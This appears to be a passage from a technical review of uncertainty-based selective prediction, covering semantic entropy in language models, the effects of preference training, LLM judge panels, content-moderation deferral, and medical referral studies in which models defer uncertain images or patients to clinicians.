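Kossen and colleagues gave Llama 2 each trivia question with a passage that contained the answer. Accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's estimates also fell, even though it had not been trained with such passages. This suggests that the probe tracks the model's uncertainty and not just the type of question.

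These probes detected wrong answers about as well as probes trained directly on correctness when the questions came from a familiar source. On new question sets, their AUROC was 0.08 higher for the smallest Llama 2 and 0.11 higher for Mistral 7B. They still did worse than sampling ten answers.

### Repeated sampling is not a posterior

All ten answers come from the same weights. Farquhar and colleagues varied only the random seed and did not try to separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. Sampling a thousand answers would estimate $p(y \mid x, \theta)$ more precisely for that one $\theta$, but would not bring the estimate any closer to the posterior predictive distribution. The spread of the answers also depends on the sampling temperature, which the user chooses.

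As with the disputed X-ray, plausible settings of the weights may disagree about a drug's dose. If one almost always gives 5 mg and another almost always gives 50 mg, answers sampled from just one of them will usually match, so their entropy will be low. The system would send the question to the pharmacist only if it sampled weights as well as answers.

Entropy under fixed weights can still reflect missing knowledge. If Aitchison is right that pre-training on fresh text optimizes for the Bayesian average, a model may have learned to spread its probability over several answers when a fact was rare in its training text. But this depends on how well pre-training worked, and later training may undo the effect.

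With several weight samples, there are two ways to average the probability of a text:

$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s}\prod_{t} p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x, \theta^{(s)})}_{\text{sequence level}} \qquad \underbrace{\prod_{t}\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s} p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x, \theta^{(s)})}_{\text{token level}}$$

If one weight sample gives each token of a two-token answer a probability of 0.9, and another gives each 0.1, the sequence-level average is (0.81 + 0.01)/2 = 0.41, while the token-level average is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The sequence-level average matches the Bayesian prediction, because the same setting of the weights applies to the whole answer. It also allows each model to generate its answers separately, whereas token-level averaging combines all the models' probabilities at every token.

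In *Uncertainty-Aware Decoding with Minimum Bayes Risk*, Daheim, Meister and colleagues (2025) generate answers from several weight samples, pool them, and pick the one most similar on average to the rest. They fine-tuned an adapter on a 2-billion-weight model with IVON and measured translation quality by BLEU, a score for word overlap with a human translation. From English to German, the mean weights scored 19.7, four samples from one fitted Gaussian scored 20.9, and four separately trained adapters scored 21.2. But on a news summarisation task, the Gaussian samples scored slightly below an ordinarily trained model.

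For smaller translation models trained from scratch, samples from one Gaussian gave no consistent gain over a single model with the same amount of computation. Separately trained models gave a consistent gain, raising BLEU from 34.5 to 36.0 in one German–English test. In general, quality improved more when the models' outputs differed more.

The average similarity can also serve as a review score, since a low value means the sampled outputs have little in common. On the German–English task, this score worked well even with one model, and better with several. But when Daheim and colleagues generated candidates by searching for high-probability sentences instead of sampling, the single-model score failed completely, while the score from separately trained models still ranked the translations well. This is the most direct evidence that weight samples help decide which texts to withhold. But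 it concerns translation quality rather than factual errors, and the score is not an entropy.

### Wrong answers with zero entropy

A review rule has to work at a low error rate, which an AUROC of 0.79 does not guarantee. In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) tested four models with 3 to 8 billion weights on TriviaQA, BioASQ (biomedical questions) and MedicalQA (open-ended medical questions). They compared semantic entropy with a correctness probe, a logistic regression trained on labelled examples to predict from a model's activations whether its answer will be correct. The table shows the AUROC for detecting wrong answers on TriviaQA and the rank correlation between the two scores.

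| Model | Semantic entropy | Correctness probe | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.54 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.34 |

Neither score is best for every model. The correlations are moderate, so the two scores often disagree about which answers are doubtful.

For Qwen, many questions had a semantic entropy of almost exactly zero, including many that it answered incorrectly. This is partly a limit of small samples. With ten answers, the lowest possible entropy above zero is 0.33, when nine agree and one differs. If a model gives the same wrong answer 95% of the time, all ten samples will agree in 60% of cases.

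No threshold can separate answers with the same entropy. Suppose the answers to 400 of 1,000 questions have zero entropy, and 60 of those answers are wrong. The strictest threshold that accepts any answers accepts all 400, with an error rate of 15%. A hospital that wants an error rate of 5% would have to send every question to the pharmacist. More held-out cases or a better method of choosing the threshold would not help.

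Similarly, using entropy to choose which BioASQ questions Ministral answered brought the error rate down to 15% only when the model answered almost none of them. When Phillips and colleagues tuned the threshold on one set of questions to meet a strict error target, the error rate on new questions was well above that target.

They then combined an entropy score and the correctness probe in a logistic regression. The probe gave a higher risk to many wrong answers with zero entropy, so the combination could separate answers that entropy alone could not. Averaged over the four models, it improved the AUROC on all three question sets for every entropy score they tried. It also generally narrowed the gap between target and actual error rates, but did not do so reliably for semantic entropy on MedicalQA, the hardest set. The models got many of those questions wrong, which also made the probe harder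 to calibrate.

The probe adds little computation, but it needs labelled answers, and semantic entropy still requires sampling multiple answers. The combination had a slight advantage because it was trained on the same questions as the probe. The experiments cover only short factual answers from four small models, and the zero-entropy cluster was mainly a problem for one of them. Larger models could therefore do better or worse.

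### How later training changes entropy

After pre-training, developers usually train a model on people's preferences between pairs of answers. This can reduce entropy without adding any knowledge. The standard objective rewards preferred answers and penalises departures from the starting model $p_0$, with a constant $\beta$ that sets the strength of the penalty. If a share $w$ of raters prefer answer A to answer B, the best policy under the usual model of preferences satisfies

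$$\frac{p(A)}{p(B)} = \frac{p_0(A)}{p_0(B)} \left(\frac{w}{1-w}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

Suppose the starting model gives A and B equal probability, 60% of raters prefer A, and $\beta = 0.1$. After training, the ratio of A's probability to B's is $1.5^{10} \approx 58$, so the model produces A 98% of the time. The entropy falls from 0.69 to 0.09, although 40% of raters prefer B. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) concludes from this kind of analysis that the objective greatly over-represents the majority view and produces high confidence on almost every output.

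Liu (2026) measured the effect of this later training on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, in *The Alignment Tax*. For the 14-billion-weight Qwen3, all the sampled answers fell into one group on 1.0% of questions before the training and on 28.5% after it. Semantic entropy is zero on every such question, so it cannot separate right answers from wrong ones among them, and its AUROC there is 0.5 by construction.

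The effect varies widely between models. The share was 5.5% for a small Llama 3 model and 1.0% for Mistral 7B. In one series of models derived from Mistral, it was zero for the base model, 1.5% after training on example answers and 4.0% after preference training. Another training recipe produced only 0.5%. The share also depends on how answers are grouped. In Liu's main test, 40% of questions had a single group when answers were grouped by shared word pairs, and 79% when a different model compared their overall similarity. Preference training can therefore make semantic entropy uninformative on many questions, but it doesn't always.

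Token entropy fell less, from an average of 1.18 before later training to 0.78 after preference training in the Mistral series. On questions with a single group of answers, it still detected errors with an AUROC of 0.60, which is weak but better than chance. On arithmetic word problems, the AUROC was 0.72, and keeping only the half of the answers that had the lowest token entropy raised accuracy from 84% to 93%.

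Reasoning models, which write out long solutions before answering, usually go through reinforcement learning in which a program checks the final answer. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Invisible Leash?* that this training sometimes raises average token entropy while lowering the entropy of the final answers. In these cases, the model varies its steps more but reaches the same answer more often. After such training, a review rule based on token entropy might flag more answers, while a rule based on the entropy of final answers might flag fewer.

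More consistent answers are often better. On a hard graph-colouring task, a 1.5-billion-weight model solved 12% of problems on the first attempt before this training and 96% after it. But training also made some right answers harder to reach. On a task that involved counting legs, first-attempt success rose from 4% to 28%, but with 1,024 attempts per problem the original model solved 40% of the problems and the trained model solved only 30%. A right answer that does not appear in 1,024 attempts is very unlikely to appear in ten, and semantic entropy then depends only on whether the wrong answers differ from one another.

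Wu and colleagues did not test whether the entropy of final answers predicts errors. None of these experiments tests semantic entropy on the strongest current models or on agents, which carry out long series of actions. The largest model that Phillips and colleagues tested has 8 billion weights, and the GPT-4 biographies date from 2024 or earlier. These results are a weak guide to a frontier model because it makes fewer mistakes and its later training may have made the remaining mistakes more consistent.

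### Panels of model judges

Developers often use language models to judge which of two answers is better, and take the majority vote of several models. In *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026) studied how to tell which of these decisions a person should check. One of their scores is the entropy of the panel's average probability. An average of 0.5 can come from four judges that all give 0.5, or from two that give 0.98 and two that give 0.02. The ambiguous and disputed X-rays had the same predictive entropy for the same reason. However, the judges are different models, not draws from a posterior.

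Their second score distinguishes these two panels. It predicts each judge's probability from the other judges' probabilities and measures the mismatch by cross-entropy. A simplified version, which averages the other judges' log-odds, gives 0.69 for the unsure panel and 1.51 for the divided one.

Neither score flags a panel that is confidently unanimous and wrong, which can easily happen when models share training data and biases. A third score therefore measures how much the probabilities change when the two answers swap places or the instructions change. Ba and colleagues convert each score to a percentile $z$, compared with a reference set of unlabelled cases, and combine the three:

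$$\text{risk} = 1 - \bigl[(1-z_1)(1-z_2)(1-z_3)\bigr]^{1/3}$$

Percentiles of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5 give a risk of 0.71, compared with a plain average of 0.63, so one high percentile raises the risk more than it would raise an average.

On Chatbot Arena, where people compare two chatbots' replies, the majority vote of 17 models disagreed with the human choice 34% of the time. The combined score detected these errors with an AUROC of 0.70, compared with 0.67 for the best of four simpler scores. If people reviewed the riskier half of the decisions, 20% of the rest would still be wrong. On the academic questions in MMLU, the majority vote was wrong 23% of the time overall and 6% of the time in the safer half. The combined score came first on all five benchmarks, but by as little as 0.004 in AUROC, and the smallest benchmark had only 40 test cases.

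### Content moderation

Online platforms use models to remove harmful posts and pass uncertain ones to people. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) had nine models label posts as breaking a rule, not breaking it, or inconclusive, with separate inconclusive options for missing evidence and unclear rules. They compared an entropy rule with a trained predictor of errors, which used the label's probabilities, the model's stated confidence and whether it had chosen an inconclusive option.

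In a test of GPT-4o mini on a set of text posts, the estimated cost was \$127 with no human review, \$138 with the entropy rule and \$38 with the trained predictor. The entropy rule did worse than no review because it sent too many correct items to reviewers, out of 339 sent from a total of about 900. A review cost about 0.64 times as much as an error, so by Chow's rule only items with an error probability above about 64% were worth reviewing. The published F1 scores imply that about 35% of the items sent by the entropy rule were errors, compared with 71% for the predictor. A stricter entropy threshold could have avoided the extra cost, since a threshold that sent nothing would have cost the same as no review.

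The predictor reduces cost by about 7%, rather than 70%, because the cost formula counts the benefit of catching an error twice. It adds the cost of each missed error and also subtracts the cost of each caught one. A review costs 0.64 times as much as an error, so catching an error should save 0.36 of its cost, but the formula counts a saving of 1.36. The same F1 scores imply that the predictor caught about 105 of the 150 errors with 148 reviews. If the benefit is counted once, the predictor's total cost, in units of one error, is 45 + 148 × 0.64 = 140, compared with 150 for no review. The entropy rule's total is about 250.

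The predictor also ranked errors better than entropy did for GPT-4o mini, with an AUROC of 0.93 against 0.83. For the stronger GPT-4o, the two were nearly equal, at 0.906 for the predictor and 0.905 for entropy. When Bachar and colleagues asked the models to reason step by step before choosing a label, confidence rose and calibration got worse, so they left those runs out of their results. The written reasoning probably determines the label before the model outputs it, which leaves little entropy in the final token.

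In a study of content moderation, *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (Yadav, 2026) tested whether a cheap commercial model's uncertainty could identify the comments people disagreed on most. The test used 142,658 comments that several people had rated for toxicity. Uncertainty was measured by how close the model's probability was to 0.5, which ranks cases exactly as entropy does when there are two answers. This measure failed to identify the most disputed comments, with an AUROC of 0.46. The model was often confident about sarcastic comments that divided the raters. Asking six narrower questions, such as whether the comment was a threat or an insult, and averaging the entropies of the answers raised the AUROC to 0.75.

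The model's own confidence, however, was the better guide for reducing the expected loss from wrong decisions. A platform that wants people to settle contested cases therefore needs a different score from one that wants to avoid serious mistakes. Yadav also compared the model with 14 much larger ones, including versions of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 5, but on only 56 comments. The larger models stated a probability in words, and the test measured how well they classified comments, not whether their uncertainty revealed errors.

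Semantic entropy is also a modest predictor of human disagreement. In *Knowing When to Escalate*, Wawer and Chudziak (2026) had five copies of a small GPT-5.4 model judge 1,000 comments, each from a different assigned perspective, such as preventing harm or protecting free speech. The entropy of the five votes predicted strong disagreement among human raters with an AUROC of 0.66, compared with 0.67 for semantic entropy from ten samples of a single copy. A score that also compared the written justifications reached 0.72. It gave extra weight to comments on which the copies gave similar reasons but reached different verdicts, since these disagreements may reflect differences in values more than in facts.

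Sometimes a reviewer finds that an uncertain output was correct and the recorded label was incomplete. For *PyMETA*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to identify the error in students' Python programs. The official label included only the first error that appeared when the program ran. Experts took the 60 programs with the highest predictive entropy, fixed one error at a time and reran each program. In 52% of them, the classifier had identified an error that was present.

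## Medical referral studies and what the experts add

Most medical studies of uncertainty-based referral are retrospective simulations. Researchers take images with known diagnoses, set aside the ones the model is least certain about, and report its accuracy on the rest. No doctor reads the images that were set aside, so these simulations show whether the model is more uncertain when it is wrong, but not how well doctors would diagnose the images referred to them. Only a few studies have involved real clinicians, and their results are less encouraging than those of the simulations.

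### Diabetic retinopathy

Diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, is a leading cause of blindness among people of working age. Screening programmes photograph the retina to find the damage early. Leibig, Allken and colleagues (2017), in *Leveraging uncertainty information from deep neural networks for disease detection*, used such photographs for a large early test of referral with Monte Carlo dropout. They trained one network to detect mild or worse disease and another to detect moderate or worse disease, using 35,126 images from a competition on the website Kaggle. They tested the networks on 53,576 other images from the competition and on Messidor, a separate French collection of 1,200 images.

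They measured uncertainty by the standard deviation of the predicted probability across dropout passes, and found that predictive entropy worked about as well. When the network that detected mild disease referred the 20% of Kaggle images it was most uncertain about, its accuracy on the rest rose from about 87% to about 90%.

They also measured how well the networks separated diseased eyes from healthy ones among the retained images. They used the AUC, which is the AUROC calculation applied to diseased and healthy eyes, ranked by predicted probability of disease.

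| Test images | Disease to detect | AUC, no referral | 10% referred | 20% referred | 30% referred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle | Mild or worse | 0.889 | 0.898 | 0.908 | 0.918 |
| Kaggle | Moderate or worse | 0.927 | 0.938 | 0.947 | 0.956 |
| Messidor | Mild or worse | 0.936 | 0.948 | 0.956 | 0.968 |
| Messidor | Moderate or worse | 0.955 | 0.965 | 0.973 | 0.978 |

Referral helped as much on Messidor as on Kaggle, although the networks had not been trained on Messidor images. On Messidor they met the minimum standard of Britain's National Health Service without referring any images. The standard requires a test to detect 85% of diseased eyes and clear 80% of healthy ones. On Kaggle, the networks had to refer up to 30% of the images to meet British standards, depending on the task and the standard. Messidor therefore seems to be the easier collection, and good results there are little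 evidence of how well the approach would work with worse cameras or less typical patients.

*Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks* (2022) describes a test in which networks trained on photographs with at most moderate disease had to recognise severe disease. Their AUC improved, and accuracy on the retained images rose steadily as they referred more. Many methods became almost perfectly accurate well before they had referred every image. But severe disease has more obvious signs, so the change in severity probably made the task easier.

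Leibig and colleagues concluded that their results required a Bayesian method. When they switched dropout off and used the entropy of the network's single prediction, referral helped less. For mild disease, referring up to about 30% of the images by this score gave a lower AUC than referring images at random. This seems to conflict with the work of Bernhardt and colleagues, who later ran tests that included retinal photographs and found no consistent advantage for dropout over ordinary confidence.

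Part of the conflict may come from the measure, because the AUC can fall even when referral removes many errors. Suppose 100 of 400 patients have the disease. The network predicts a 0.6 probability of disease for 60 of them and for 50 healthy patients, and 0.05 for everyone else. With a cutoff of 0.5, it is wrong on 90 patients, or 22.5%. If it refers the 110 patients at 0.6, it is wrong on 40 of the remaining 290, or 13.8%. But all the remaining patients have the same predicted probability, so the AUC falls from 0.72 to 0.50.

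Akram, Adnan and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware diabetic retinopathy detection using deep learning enhanced by Bayesian approaches*, report a much larger benefit from dropout. Their network was 97.7% accurate with Monte Carlo dropout, 94.2% with variational inference and 91.4% with a point estimate. Averaging over dropout masks rarely changes accuracy this much, and it made almost no difference in Shen and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, so the gap probably comes mostly from differences in training. Higher accuracy doesn't show that the remaining errors have high entropy.

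Dropout uncertainty was a poor way to detect images that were not of retinas. Leibig and colleagues tested their networks on about 49,000 ordinary photographs of objects and animals. Average uncertainty was higher than for retinal images, but the values overlapped, especially with those for the Kaggle retinal images, because uncertainty was also high for many real retinas. The team then trained another network to reconstruct the internal features of retinal images. It reconstructed the features of ordinary photographs much less accurately, so its reconstruction error detected them better than dropout uncertainty did.

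### Brain tumours and the arithmetic of referral

Sharma (2026), in *Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction*, trained networks to classify brain MRI scans as one of three tumour types or "no tumour". An early version was 98.9% accurate, but about a third of the 7,200 images were near-copies of others, and a random split had put near-copies in both the training and the test data. When Sharma kept each group of near-copies in the same set, accuracy fell to about 96%.

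The final test ranked 1,112 scans by predictive entropy, computed from 20 dropout passes. Setting aside the 5% with the highest entropy raised accuracy on the rest from 96.2% to 98.0% for a Vision Transformer, and from 96.4% to 98.0% for a ResNet-50.

The transformer misclassifies 3.85 out of 100 scans on average. After it defers 5, it misclassifies about 2% of the other 95, or 1.93 scans. The 5 deferred scans therefore contain about 1.9 errors, half of the total. The transformer had classified the other 3.1 deferred scans (62%) correctly.

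The accuracy of the whole system also depends on the expert. With coverage $c$, selective risk $r$ and expert accuracy $a$ on the deferred cases, it is

$$c\,(1-r) + (1-c)\,a.$$

For the transformer, $c = 0.95$ and $r = 0.0203$, which gives:

| Expert's accuracy on the deferred scans | Accuracy of the whole system |
|---|---|
| 100% | 98.1% |
| 90% | 97.6% |
| 80% | 97.1% |
| 62% | 96.2% |
| 50% | 95.6% |

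The transformer alone is 96.2% accurate on all scans and 98.0% accurate on the retained scans, so a radiologist improves overall accuracy only by being right on more than 62% of the deferred scans. A radiologist who is right on half of them makes the system less accurate than the transformer alone.

The scans all come from one public collection that does not identify patients, so images of the same patient could be in both the training and test data. That could make entropy look more reliable than it would be on new patients. Sharma also did not rank the scans by the entropy of a single pass with dropout off, so the experiment does not show whether the 20 passes improved the choice of scans.

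### When uncertainty does not find the errors

Sunitha and Vellingiri (2026), in *An explainable dual-branch transformer–ConvNeXt framework for robust lung histopathology classification*, found that their network's uncertainty score did not help identify its errors. The network classifies small images of lung tissue as benign or as one of two types of cancer. With predictions averaged over dropout passes, it misclassified 114 of 2,250 test images. The researchers had expected the score to be higher on these errors, but it averaged 0.0261 on the wrong answers and 0.0269 on the right ones. Setting aside the most uncertain images did not preferentially remove errors, so they withdrew an earlier claim that the score could support referral.

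Sunitha and Vellingiri attribute this to their training methods. They had used label smoothing, blended images with blended labels, and a loss that gives less weight to easy examples, all of which discourage confident predictions. They argue that these methods pulled the probabilities towards the middle for easy and hard images alike, which also reduced the variation between passes. Dropout itself had little effect, typically changing the probabilities by less than three percentage points.

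Sunitha and Vellingiri measured uncertainty by the variation between passes, not by predictive entropy. The two measures can disagree completely, as on the ambiguous X-ray, where all the samples agreed but the entropy was at its maximum. They suggest trying entropy or mutual information, stronger dropout, or a small ensemble. Sharma's networks also used label smoothing and 30% dropout, and their entropy found errors, although on different data. The lung result is therefore a good reason not to rely on variation alone, but weak evidence against entropy. The two measures had worked equally well on retinal images, so each new model needs its own test.

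A weak uncertainty score can look useful when a test contains few errors. In *Deep learning-based genetic disease prediction with Monte Carlo (MC) dropout uncertainty estimation*, Keerthana and Hussain (2026) trained a small network to sort patient records into five groups, such as sickle-cell disease and cystic fibrosis, from twelve measurements. The network got 10 of 150 test records wrong. When they divided the records into thirds by predictive entropy, the lowest third contained 3 errors, the middle third 1 and the highest third 6.

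Keerthana and Hussain conclude that uncertainty can help choose records for further evaluation. But a random ranking would put 6 or more of the 10 errors in the most uncertain third about 7% of the time. Their AURC was 0.0662, close to the roughly 0.0667 expected from a random ranking, which is the overall error rate. This is mainly because 3 errors were in the most certain third, and the AURC gives such errors a lot of weight. They also could not confirm that the records came from real patients.

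The model's accuracy on the cases it defers makes these studies easier to compare, because referral helps only if the expert does better than that:

| Cases | Share deferred | Model's accuracy on deferred cases | Accuracy of model alone | Accuracy with a perfect expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain tumours (transformer) | 5% | 62% | 96.2% | 98.1% |
| Mild retinopathy, Kaggle | 20% | About 75% | About 87% | About 92% |
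| Genetic disease records | 33% | 88% | 93.3% | 97.3% |
| Lung tissue | 5% | About 95% | 94.9% | 95.2% |

The lung row is based on the assumption that the score picks cases no better than chance, as the flat result suggests. A pathologist would then have to be right on more than 95% of the deferred images to improve on the network. The expert has to be more accurate when the uncertainty score ranks cases less well.

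### Reviewing outlines

Many medical networks outline an organ or a lesion instead of naming a disease. A doctor must then decide whether the outline is good enough to use. Duan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, tested predictive entropy to help with this decision on MRI scans of infected spines. They trained the networks at one hospital, combined five of them, each run 30 times with dropout, and averaged the entropy over the scan to get one score per patient.

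They called an outline unreliable if its Dice score was below 0.80. The Dice score is twice the area shared by the network's outline and a radiologist's, divided by the sum of the two areas, so 1 means a perfect match. They chose the entropy threshold using data from the first hospital, then applied it to 50 patients from two other hospitals. The threshold flagged 84% of the unreliable outlines, and 71% of the outlines it flagged were unreliable.

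These percentages imply that about 19 of the 50 outlines were unreliable. The threshold flagged about 22 outlines, including 16 of the unreliable ones, and missed the other 3. It therefore caught most of the unreliable outlines at two new hospitals, but a doctor would have had to check nearly half of the scans. With so few patients, the true share of unreliable outlines that the threshold catches could be from 62% to 95%.

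Nine doctors then judged 30 of the outlines, half of them with a coloured map of the entropy laid over the scan. With the map, their average trust in the outlines rose from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5, and their review time fell from 45 to 39 seconds. Duan and colleagues present this as a benefit, but the average doesn't show whether trust rose on good outlines and fell on bad ones, as it should. They also didn't measure whether the doctors caught more errors. The map highlighted the faulty region in four of the five worst outlines, so a doctor who relied on it could have missed the error in the fifth.

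Yan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-based multi-organ contour quality assurance with uncertainty estimation*, studied how the amount of review depends on the target. In some radiotherapy for prostate cancer, staff redraw the organ outlines while the patient lies on the treatment table, so they have little time to check them. The network labels the outlines "acceptable" or "revision required", one scan slice at a time. If the entropy of a prediction is above a threshold, a clinician checks that slice.

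For the prostate, Yan and colleagues first chose a threshold meant to let the network catch 98% of the faulty outlines among the slices it decided alone. On 31 new patients, the network caught 98.6% of them and sent 3.2% of the slices to a clinician. They then chose a stricter threshold meant to catch every faulty outline, which it did on the same patients, but it sent 33.9% of the slices for review (204 of about 600, instead of 19).

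The true workload would be larger, because a clinician also has to correct the outlines that the network confidently marks as faulty, as it did for more than half of the prostate slices in this test. Yan and colleagues created the faulty half of the outlines by slightly shifting, stretching or roughening ones that clinicians had approved. Real mistakes may look different and be harder to find.

### How accurate are experts on deferred cases?

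An expert's overall accuracy can be a poor predictor of their accuracy on deferred cases. A radiologist who is right on 97 of 100 brain scans might be right on 94 of the 95 easier ones but only 3 of the 5 that the network defers. This 60% accuracy is below the 62% that Sharma's transformer achieves on those scans, so referring them would slightly lower the system's accuracy.

Several results suggest that uncertain cases are often hard for people too. On the retinal images, the network was most uncertain mostly about disease grades next to the boundary between "healthy" and "diseased". Leibig and colleagues also looked at patients whose two eyes had different labels, which made it unclear whether to call the patient diseased. Images from these patients made up nearly 20% of those referred at one threshold, but only about 8% of those retained. On the lung images, almost all the errors came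 from confusing the two types of cancer, which pathologists also confuse.

A doctor may have information that the network lacks. A pathologist can order another stain for a doubtful tissue sample, and an eye specialist can examine the patient. Referral may therefore be worthwhile even if the doctor would do no better than the network on the image alone. A fair test would give doctors everything they normally use, which simulations based on old images rarely do.

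It is also hard to know who is right on an ambiguous case. The "correct" answer usually comes from other doctors, so an expert's measured accuracy partly reflects agreement with them. In the spinal study, one radiologist drew all the reference outlines. The brain tumour collection includes no information about who labelled the scans. If a label is wrong, a network's correct, low-entropy prediction can be counted as a confident error.

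### What happens when the model says it has deferred

Even a retrospective simulation that uses real doctors' answers assumes that a doctor who diagnosed a case without AI would make the same diagnosis after a model had deferred it. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) tested this assumption with wildlife conservation images in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*. They varied whether people saw the model's prediction and whether they knew that the system had deferred. What people were told significantly changed their accuracy.

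Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) ran the most informative medical test so far, reported in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*. They recruited 259 clinicians in nine US states and showed them the records of real hospital patients who had trouble breathing. Each patient could have any combination of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease, or none. The clinicians decided which of three treatments to give.

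Each clinician went through nine patients:

1. For the first three, they worked without AI.
2. For the other six, the researchers randomly assigned them to one of two groups. One group saw the model's score for every condition, including wrong ones. The other group saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the wrong scores.
3. Clinicians in the deferral group first had to confirm that they understood the message. It meant that the model might or might not believe the patient had the condition.

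The results below cover only the conditions on which the model deferred or would have deferred. A false negative is a failure to treat a condition the patient has, and a false positive is an unnecessary treatment.

| Setting | Accuracy | False negative rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Wrong prediction shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Model defers | 55% | 42% | 41% |

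Wrong predictions misled the clinicians, and hiding those predictions recovered some of the lost accuracy. The difference between 55% and 62% was not statistically significant, but the rise in false negatives was. Of every 100 conditions that needed treatment, clinicians left 31 untreated when they worked alone and 42 when the model deferred. The false positive rate returned almost exactly to its original level, so deferral made clinicians less likely to treat, not simply less accurate.

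Jabbour and colleagues suggest two reasons. Clinicians may have taken the missing score as a sign that the condition was absent, even though they had confirmed that it did not mean this. The visible scores may also have drawn their attention to other conditions. The second reason applies only when a model answers several questions about one patient and withholds some of the answers. In the wildlife study, people saw either all of the model's output or none of it, and deferral reduced the harm from wrong predictions, according to Jabbour and colleagues.

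Experience with such tools may help. Deferral raised the false negative rate by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used one at work and by 2 points among those who had. However, the experienced group was also older and included a larger share of physicians, and the study was too small to test the difference formally. Training might therefore reduce the problem, but participants in this experiment received at most a short introduction.

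The design has some weaknesses. Clinicians always assessed the patients without AI first, so tiredness or practice could have affected the comparison. They also answered an online survey, with no real patient at risk. But both groups followed the same order of conditions, and the false positive rate rose in only one group, which tiredness alone would not explain.

The researchers used the correct diagnoses, not entropy, to choose which predictions to withhold. They hid every wrong prediction and a few correct ones, so that about 11% of the hidden predictions were right. An entropy threshold would be much less selective. On the brain scans, 62% of the predictions it withheld were right, so a doctor who saw only a deferral message would miss more correct predictions than wrong ones. A hospital could instead show each prediction with its uncertainty, but then some doctors would follow wrong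 predictions.

This experiment also shows how much a simulation can overstate the benefit of deferral. The clinicians achieved an accuracy of 55% on the withheld conditions. A simulation that reused their unaided answers would have predicted 62%, and one that assumed perfect experts would have predicted 100%. The clinicians still did far better than the model, which was right on 11%, but in the brain tumour example an expert with 55% accuracy would make the system worse than the network alone.

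### Workload and shared reading

A hospital may accept a referral system that doesn't improve accuracy if it saves enough of its doctors' time. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* describes a system that grades scarring of the liver and decides for each patient whether to use a network's reading or a radiologist's. The system reduced the radiologists' readings by 74% to 92%. The network was better at grading early scarring and the radiologists were better at grading cirrhosis, the most advanced stage, so each could make up for some of the other's weaknesses.

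The paper compares this approach with CoDoC, a 2023 system that also uses a model's confidence scores to combine the strengths of AI and radiologists. Both are closer to learned deferral than to a plain entropy threshold, because they account for where the human reader does well. The liver paper also warns that showing radiologists the AI's result can bias them, and that senior radiologists may prefer their own judgement. Choosing one reader per patient avoids showing the result, but Jabbour and colleagues found that knowing the AI deferred can also influence a clinician.

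Another way to save time is to have a person read every image but replace the second human reader with a model. Research centres that grade retinal photographs often have two people read each one, and a third settles disagreements. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening* reports that replacing one of the first two readers with a model, while still having another person settle disagreements, substantially reduced human reading and performed comparably in some settings.

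This arrangement can catch low-entropy errors because the human reader sees the image whether or not the model is confident. In the brain tumour example, an entropy threshold that refers 5% of scans leaves half of the model's errors unchecked. With shared reading, a person could find those errors but would have to read 100 scans instead of 5.
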